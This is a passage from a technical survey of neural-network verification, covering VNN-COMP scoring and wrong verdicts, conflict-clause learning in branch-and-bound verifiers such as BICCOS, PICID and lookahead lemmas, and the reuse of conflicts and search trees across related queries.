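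SoundnessBench is an exception, because its designers hid counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. SuperSimple found none, Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. Those 45 are more than half of the 80 extra counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found across the 16 benchmarks. The scores do not show whether α,β-CROWN found them through branching or through a stronger attack. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may also have helped.

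### Wrong verdicts

A wrong SAT verdict is usually easy to detect, because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample. In the 2020 experiments, Reluplex returned SAT on several of the 81 artificial networks with highly correlated layers, although every property in that set was true. A mixed-integer solver given the ReLU equations without special handling returned several invalid counterexamples on the collision-prediction network. Some of that network's properties are very close to the boundary between true and false. Bunel and colleagues counted wrong answers from Reluplex as unsolved, and they saw no errors on ACAS Xu.

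Rounding makes even this check less certain. The organisers of VNN-COMP said in 2025 that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools with no tolerance for such differences and again with a small tolerance, and the only change in the ranking was that the fifth and sixth tools swapped places.

Allowing a tolerance can instead make a correct proof look wrong. The one-input network from earlier sections has a lowest output of −0.5, at x = 0. If the forbidden outputs are y ≤ −0.50005, the query is UNSAT. But the output at x = 0 misses the forbidden set by only 0.00005, so a check with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept x = 0 as a counterexample.

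Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the SAT verdict still earns full points but does not count against a tool that returned UNSAT. In the example, both verdicts would earn 10 points.

The penalty counts for 2026 include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts. Agate, an early-stage tool that came last, received 955 penalties, and its developer says a late bug in the code for writing counterexamples contributed to its poor result. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers on safeNLP and 27 on SoundnessBench, but it also received 86 and 8 penalties, which reduced its score on both benchmarks to zero. If the penalised answers had counted as unsolved, NeuralSAT would have gained about 140 points and finished third instead of fourth.

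Wrong UNSAT verdicts are harder to detect. The organisers penalise one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so errors can go unnoticed. This may have happened on the vision transformer benchmark, where a tool called ACT returned UNSAT on all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may be right, but the competition has no independent proof that all 200 verdicts are correct. ACT also received ten penalties on two other benchmarks.

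SobolBox shows more clearly that an UNSAT verdict in the competition is not always a proof. It samples inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs, then returns UNSAT if the extremes it finds are all allowed. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, because a search can miss the true extreme. SobolBox still received points for 204 UNSAT verdicts and scored 100 on two benchmarks. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The actual threshold is lower, since some wrong guesses go undetected.

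Requiring a proof that a separate program can check would close this gap. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal for the competition. SoundnessBench helps expose false proofs because its designers know where they hid the counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on that benchmark.

### Rankings of whole tools and the timing of splits

α,β-CROWN led the competition without repairing candidates. No team entered a version of it with repair, so the results are not evidence that repair would make it slower or less successful. α,β-CROWN also combines fast bound propagation, cutting planes and several kinds of branching, and it uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. Its total score does not measure how much each of these contributes.

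Some differences between tools have little to do with how they search. Teams choose their own settings, and many tune them for particular benchmarks, while NeuralSAT runs without tuning. A tool scores nothing on a benchmark if it cannot handle the network's operations. Participants also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which enter the main track.

The choice of queries can favour or disadvantage a particular tool. For the certified-training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on about 5% of them. He then chose 18 of those timeouts as part of the benchmark's 60 queries. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool, but because of this selection, the result does not measure how often it succeeds on ordinary queries.

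A change in a tool's rank may not reflect a change in its method. NeuralSAT fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, although both reports list the same version of its code. If those entries are correct, the fall must come from new competitors, improvements in other tools, and changes to the benchmarks and rules.

No two programs in these competitions or the 2020 experiments differ only in when they split. The DeepSoI experiments in Marabou come closer to such a comparison because they kept the initial bounds and the branching rule the same. In those experiments, working on a candidate before splitting let Marabou solve many more queries, and waiting longer to split mainly helped it find counterexamples.

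Those results show that repair can help a verifier based on linear programming, but not how much it would help one that starts with a strong attack and bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. SoundnessBench would be a useful test because its counterexamples are hard for attacks to find, but the 2026 results include no entry from Marabou.

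## Can a verifier reuse what its search has already ruled out?

Reusing refuted branches can produce a proof with fewer leaves than the relaxation allows, which delaying splits cannot do by itself. A basic branch-and-bound search drops a subproblem once it has proved the property there, and does not use that proof elsewhere in the tree. A verifier with clause learning records the ReLU states under which no counterexample exists, then uses the record to discard or simplify other subproblems. It can also keep the record for later queries.

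### From a refuted branch to a conflict clause

Suppose the verifier fixes ReLUs 1 and 2 as active and ReLU 3 as inactive, and its bounds show that this subproblem contains no counterexample. Every counterexample must then have ReLU 1 inactive, ReLU 2 inactive, or ReLU 3 active. This condition is called a conflict clause. It follows from the query, so the verifier can apply it anywhere in the search without losing a counterexample.

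A clause can also fix a ReLU state without a split, a step called unit propagation. If another subproblem has ReLU 1 active and ReLU 3 inactive, ReLU 2 must be inactive to satisfy the clause. The verifier adds the constraint z ≤ 0 for ReLU 2 and doesn't have to explore the active case in that subproblem.

A conflict clause states a condition that every counterexample must meet, so it may exclude states that the network produces on other inputs. The one-input network from earlier sections computes y = 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x + 0.5) and x is in [−1, 1]. If the forbidden outputs are y ≤ −0.6, "h₂ is active" is a valid clause, because y = 2h₁ cannot be negative when h₂ is inactive. h₂ is inactive for some inputs, such as x = −1, but none of them produces a forbidden output.

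### Why a shorter clause prunes more

A clause built from ten fixed ReLU states excludes one in every 1,024 combinations of states. If five of those states are enough for the refutation, a clause built from only those five excludes one in 32. Each state removed from the clause doubles the number of excluded combinations.

Shortening a clause matters even more than this count shows. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) points out that an unshortened clause does not help in the tree that produced it. Every other open subproblem left the refuted path at some split, so it has the opposite state for at least one ReLU in the clause. The clause is therefore already true there and cannot rule out the subproblem or fix the state of another ReLU.

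For example, in the one-input network, with triangles and the original ranges, splitting h₁ first led to a proof of y > −0.6 with four leaves. Suppose the verifier begins with h₁ active and refutes the leaf where h₂ is inactive. The full clause is "h₁ is inactive or h₂ is active". In the other half of the tree h₁ is inactive, so the clause is already true and the verifier must still split h₂. But an inactive h₂ is enough for the refutation, so the clause can be just "h₂ is active". Unit propagation then fixes h₂ as active in the other half, and the proof needs only three leaves.

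### Adding a SAT solver to the search

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes how to attach a SAT solver to an ordinary branch-and-bound search. For each subproblem, the verifier does the following:

1. Bound the output. If this refutes the subproblem, record a conflict clause and drop the subproblem.
2. If the result is inconclusive, give the SAT solver the recorded clauses and every ReLU state known so far, whether it comes from a split or from the bounds.
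3. If the states and clauses contradict each other, drop the subproblem.
4. Otherwise, add any states that the SAT solver derives by unit propagation.
5. Choose a ReLU that is still unstable and split it.

The SAT solver treats each ReLU as a true-or-false variable and can handle many clauses quickly, but it has no access to the network's weights. The bounding method uses the weights but works on one subproblem at a time. The verifier still branches explicitly, using its usual rule for choosing a ReLU.

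NeuralSAT gives the SAT solver a larger role by letting it choose the ReLU states. When the bounds rule out a combination of states, NeuralSAT can turn the failed check into a conflict clause. NeuralSAT's competition scores measure the whole tool, so they do not show how much the learned clauses contribute.

Zhou and colleagues see two limits in solvers of this type. A clause has no effect on a subproblem until the search has fixed nearly all of the clause's ReLUs, and a SAT engine that works only with true-or-false variables cannot use the network's bounds to shorten a clause.

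### Clauses from infeasibility proofs

PICID, the clause-learning method in Marabou, shortens clauses by examining the proof that a subproblem has no solution. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, explain that it uses Farkas' lemma. If linear constraints contradict each other, then by this lemma some weighted sum of them is an obvious falsehood, such as 0 ≤ −1. A split whose constraint has zero weight in that sum isn't needed for the contradiction, so the clause can omit it.

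Take the leaf with h₁ active and h₂ inactive, again with y ≤ −0.6. Three constraints are enough:

- 2h₁ − h₂ ≤ −0.6, because the output must be forbidden
- h₂ ≤ 0, because h₂ is inactive
- −2h₁ ≤ 0, because a ReLU output is never negative

Their sum is 0 ≤ −0.6. It does not include the constraint x ≥ 0, which came from splitting h₁, so the clause contains only "h₂ is active".

The same leaf has another contradiction, since x cannot be both at least 0 and at most −0.5. This contradiction uses both splits, so it gives the longer clause. The quality of a learned clause therefore depends on which contradiction the solver happens to find.

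Davis and Wu use Marabou with PICID as their baseline, so their experiments measure what further reasoning adds to proof-driven clauses but do not isolate the gain from PICID itself.

### Turning clauses into cutting planes

Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS, rewrites each clause as a linear constraint on the state variables δ from the mixed-integer encoding. If A is the set of ReLUs that are active in the refuted combination and I is the set of inactive ones, the constraint is

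Σ(i in A) δᵢ − Σ(i in I) δᵢ ≤ |A| − 1

If the refuted combination has ReLUs 1 and 2 active and ReLU 3 inactive, the constraint is δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₃ ≤ 1. The left side is 2 for that combination and at most 1 for every other.

Unlike the clause, the constraint applies to fractional values. A relaxation might set δ₁ and δ₂ to 0.9 and δ₃ to 0.1, which makes the left side 1.7. The constraint excludes this point before the verifier has split any of the three ReLUs. The constraint is a cutting plane of the general kind that GCP-CROWN accepts. Zhou and colleagues extended GCP-CROWN's bound propagation to handle cuts whose ReLUs the search has already split.

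In the one-input network, the unshortened clause becomes δ₁ − δ₂ ≤ 0, which leaves the root's bound at −0.75. The shortened clause becomes δ₂ ≥ 1, which raises the bound to −0.5 and proves the property.

To shorten a clause, BICCOS estimates how much each split raised the lower bound. It drops the splits with low estimates, except those whose constraints have a positive multiplier in the bound calculation, and bounds the subproblem again with only the remaining splits fixed. If the new bound still proves the property, the shorter clause is valid.

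BICCOS also changes the search to produce better clauses. It explores subproblems near the root first, because they have few fixed states and so give short clauses. The order of subproblems can then affect the total work even on an UNSAT query. Before the main search, BICCOS can grow several shallow trees with different splits. A clause from one tree is valid in all of them and can be useful in the others without being shortened.

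This table gives the percentage of images or queries that each version proved. "Solver cuts" are cuts that GCP-CROWN takes from a mixed-integer solver. The automatic version of BICCOS chooses whether to add solver cuts and the extra trees. The limit is an upper bound on the percentage that any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | Solver cuts | BICCOS, clause cuts only | BICCOS, automatic | Limit |
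|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| OVAL | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

Clause cuts helped on all five benchmarks, but solver cuts helped more on OVAL and on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Clause cuts have the advantage of not needing a mixed-integer solver. On benchmarks the size of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose networks have up to about 32 million parameters, the solver did not finish even its first linear program within 200 seconds.

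On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, clause cuts reduced the average number of subproblems from 63,810 to 18,614, with about 170 cuts per query. On TinyImageNet the average barely changed (907 without cuts, 903 with them), and on one other network it rose sharply. Each average covers only the queries that version of the verifier proved, so proving more hard queries can raise it.

### Looking for implications before a branch fails

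PICID and BICCOS both learn only from subproblems that the search has refuted. Davis and Wu's method also derives facts in advance. It fixes each unstable ReLU in each of its two states in turn and computes quick bounds. If one state leads to a contradiction, the ReLU must be in the other. If the bounds force a second ReLU into one state, the method records that the first ReLU's state implies the second's.

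In the one-input network, the method records "if h₁ is active, h₂ is active". This also means that if h₂ is inactive, h₁ is inactive. Making h₂ inactive contradicts y ≤ −0.6, so h₂ must be active in any counterexample.

These facts can shorten later clauses. If a refuted combination has both h₁ and h₂ active, h₂'s state is redundant because it follows from h₁'s. The method then fixes the remaining states one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most, until it reaches a contradiction. The states fixed up to that point form the new clause.

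The trial bounds can also tighten the ranges of other neurons. Every input makes a given ReLU either active or inactive, so the range of any other neuron must lie within the span of its two trial ranges. This span is sometimes narrower than the neuron's original range.

Davis and Wu gave Marabou 20 minutes per query. Each cell shows the result with PICID alone, then with lookahead lemmas added.

| Benchmark | UNSAT | SAT | Timeouts |
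|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99; 124 | 24; 24 | 40; 15 |
| Digit classifiers | 102; 137 | 27; 29 | 122; 85 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 242; 266 | 596; 575 | 238; 235 |

The largest gain in proofs was 34%, on the digit classifiers. On safeNLP, the verifier found 24 more proofs but 21 fewer counterexamples. Davis and Wu attribute the lost counterexamples to a change in search order, which by chance meant that the search reached some of them later.

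Much of the improvement may come from the narrower ranges rather than the clauses. For each ReLU tested, the method tightened about four ranges on ACAS Xu and three on the digit classifiers, but only 0.03 on safeNLP, where it added the smallest percentage of proofs. Only about 1% of checks against the recorded implications and clauses succeeded on all three benchmarks. But a single success can remove a large subtree, so these counts do not show which part matters more.

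The gains were smaller in α,β-CROWN, which already used BICCOS. On four image benchmarks, lookahead lemmas added 1, 2, 2 and 4 UNSAT verdicts to totals of 91, 88, 95 and 131. On one benchmark, the average number of subproblems fell by 71%, but the average time on proved queries fell by only 10%, from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. The time probably fell less because a GPU bounds many subproblems at once.

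### Keeping conflicts for the next query

Many uses of verification involve a series of similar queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, from March 2026, shows that conflicts from one query remain valid in any query that refines it. A query q₂ refines q₁ if both use the same network and the input region and forbidden set of q₂ are each contained in, or equal to, those of q₁.

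To prove this, suppose a counterexample to q₂ had a combination of ReLU states that the verifier had ruled out for q₁. The same input would lie in q₁'s region, give an output in q₁'s forbidden set and produce the same ReLU states, which is impossible.

The argument fails if the region grows. In the one-input network, suppose the forbidden outputs are y ≤ −0.4 and x is restricted to [−1, −0.2]. If h₂ is active, x is at least −0.5 and y = −x − 0.5 is at least −0.3, so the verifier records a clause saying that h₂ must be inactive. If the region is then extended to [−1, 1], the input x = 0 gives y = −0.5, which is a counterexample with h₂ active. A verifier that kept that clause would exclude this input and wrongly return UNSAT.

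A refinement of an UNSAT query is also UNSAT, so the verifier doesn't need to run it. Inherited clauses can therefore save work only if the earlier query returned SAT or timed out. In both cases, the verifier may have refuted many subproblems before it stopped.

Raya Elsaleh and her co-workers implemented this in Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

- **Robustness radius.** The verifier searches for the largest ε at which an image classifier is robust, by repeatedly testing a value between the known limits. Each query inherits conflicts from earlier queries with a larger ε.
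- **Input splitting.** If a query times out, the verifier halves the widest input range and gives both halves the conflicts found so far. Without reuse, most of the work before a timeout is wasted.
- **Sufficient features.** The verifier looks for a small set of input features that guarantees a classifier's answer even if all the other features change freely. When it fails to prove that a group of features can vary, it fixes some of them again, which makes the next region smaller.

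| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, 1,000 digit images | 315.6 s; 160 solved | 233.5 s; 185 solved | 1.35× |
| Input splitting, 491 queries | 84.1 s; 489 solved | 43.9 s; 491 solved | 1.92× |
| Sufficient features, 70 traffic signs | 848.5 features | 844.2 features | none reported |

The maximum speedup of 1.9 times comes from input splitting, on queries that checked a neural network used to certify a spacecraft docking controller. Each half of a split region lies inside the original region, so both halves can use all the conflicts inherited from earlier splits. In the radius task, more than 800 of the 1,000 images remained unsolved with reuse.

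The third task ran with a fixed time budget, so its main measure was the size of the feature set. Reuse made the sets only 0.5% smaller on average. For about the first 20 seconds, reuse gave no clear benefit and sometimes did slightly worse, but after that it tended to reach smaller sets sooner.

### Keeping the tree when the region or network changes

If the input region grows, the old refutations may no longer hold, but the old splits can still be useful. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) studies a task similar to the third one above. Its program, FaVeX, lets more and more input features vary, so the region often grows from one query to the next. FaVeX saves the fixed ReLU states at each leaf of the last search tree and starts the next query from those leaves instead of the root.

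The old leaves still cover every input in the new region, but FaVeX must bound each of them again and split those it can no longer prove. If it can still prove all L leaves, it skips the L − 1 subproblems above them, which saves slightly under half of the bounding needed to rebuild the same tree. It also avoids choosing the splits again.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban report speed-ups of up to 13 times on their smallest networks and up to 16 times on somewhat larger ones. These figures are for FaVeX as a whole, which also searches for counterexamples in a smaller space and changes how it groups the features. FaVeX did not reuse leaves on the smallest networks, so the 13-fold speed-up came from the other changes.

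FaVeX's idea of reusing leaves comes from IVAN, a 2023 method for verifying a network again after a small change, such as quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, or a repair that corrects some of the network's errors. IVAN uses splits that worked on the old network to guide the search on the new one. A saved split only makes sense if the two networks have corresponding ReLUs, and the verifier has to recompute the bounds with the new weights.

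Suppose the output of the one-input network changes from 2h₁ − h₂ to 2h₁ − 1.1h₂. The old proof of y > −0.6 split h₂ at the root and had two leaves. With the new weight, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.825 at the root, which is still inconclusive. The leaves have lower bounds of −0.55 and 0, so the property still holds in both. Starting from the leaves takes two bound computations instead of three. But if the output changes to 2h₁ − 1.3h₂, x = 0 gives y = −0.65 and the property is false. This counterexample lies in the leaf with h₂ active, so reusing that leaf's old refutation without a new check would be unsound.

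Zhang and co-workers (2025) later used the likelihood of a counterexample to guide incremental verification. A tutorial at ASE (2025), a software engineering conference, likewise ordered subproblems by how likely they seemed to contain a counterexample when verifying networks that had been quantized or repaired. In the example, the leaf with h₂ active had a margin of 0.1 in the old proof, compared with 0.6 for the other leaf. Checking the leaf with the smaller margin first finds the counterexample immediately. If the property still holds, the order saves no work, because the verifier has to recheck both leaves.

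### When reuse costs more than it saves

Long conflicts rarely apply, and Marabou's implementation of conflict reuse makes them long by recording every ReLU state on a refuted path without checking which were necessary. In the radius task, it stored an average of 107 conflicts per image and used inherited conflicts to discard a subproblem or fix a ReLU about eight times. In the feature task, it stored 92 and used inherited ones about twice. Elsaleh and her co-workers expect shorter conflicts to work better, but finding them takes further analysis.

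Some queries also have too little in common with earlier ones to inherit their conflicts. In the feature task, a query that follows an UNSAT verdict tests different features, and neither query's region contains the other's.

A large or unfinished tree can be a poor starting point even when the regions overlap. FaVeX discards the saved leaves if there are too many. When it is adding features one at a time, it also discards them after a timeout, because they would probably cause another. The unfinished tree contains splits that have not yet led to a proof, and FaVeX would have to continue from them in a larger region. Conflict reuse, by contrast, helps most after timeouts, because each conflict is a completed proof that remains valid in a smaller region.

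On easy queries there may be nothing to reuse. Of 1,000 traffic-sign images in the feature task, 930 produced no conflicts that a later query could inherit. BICCOS spends about 2 to 10 seconds growing its extra trees, which can be longer than an ordinary search takes on an easy query. Shortening clauses adds 3 to 20 seconds on hard queries. Lookahead can also delay the start of the main search. On the digit classifiers, Marabou spent a median of 38 seconds testing ReLU states and a maximum of 492 seconds, about 40% of the time allowed for the query.
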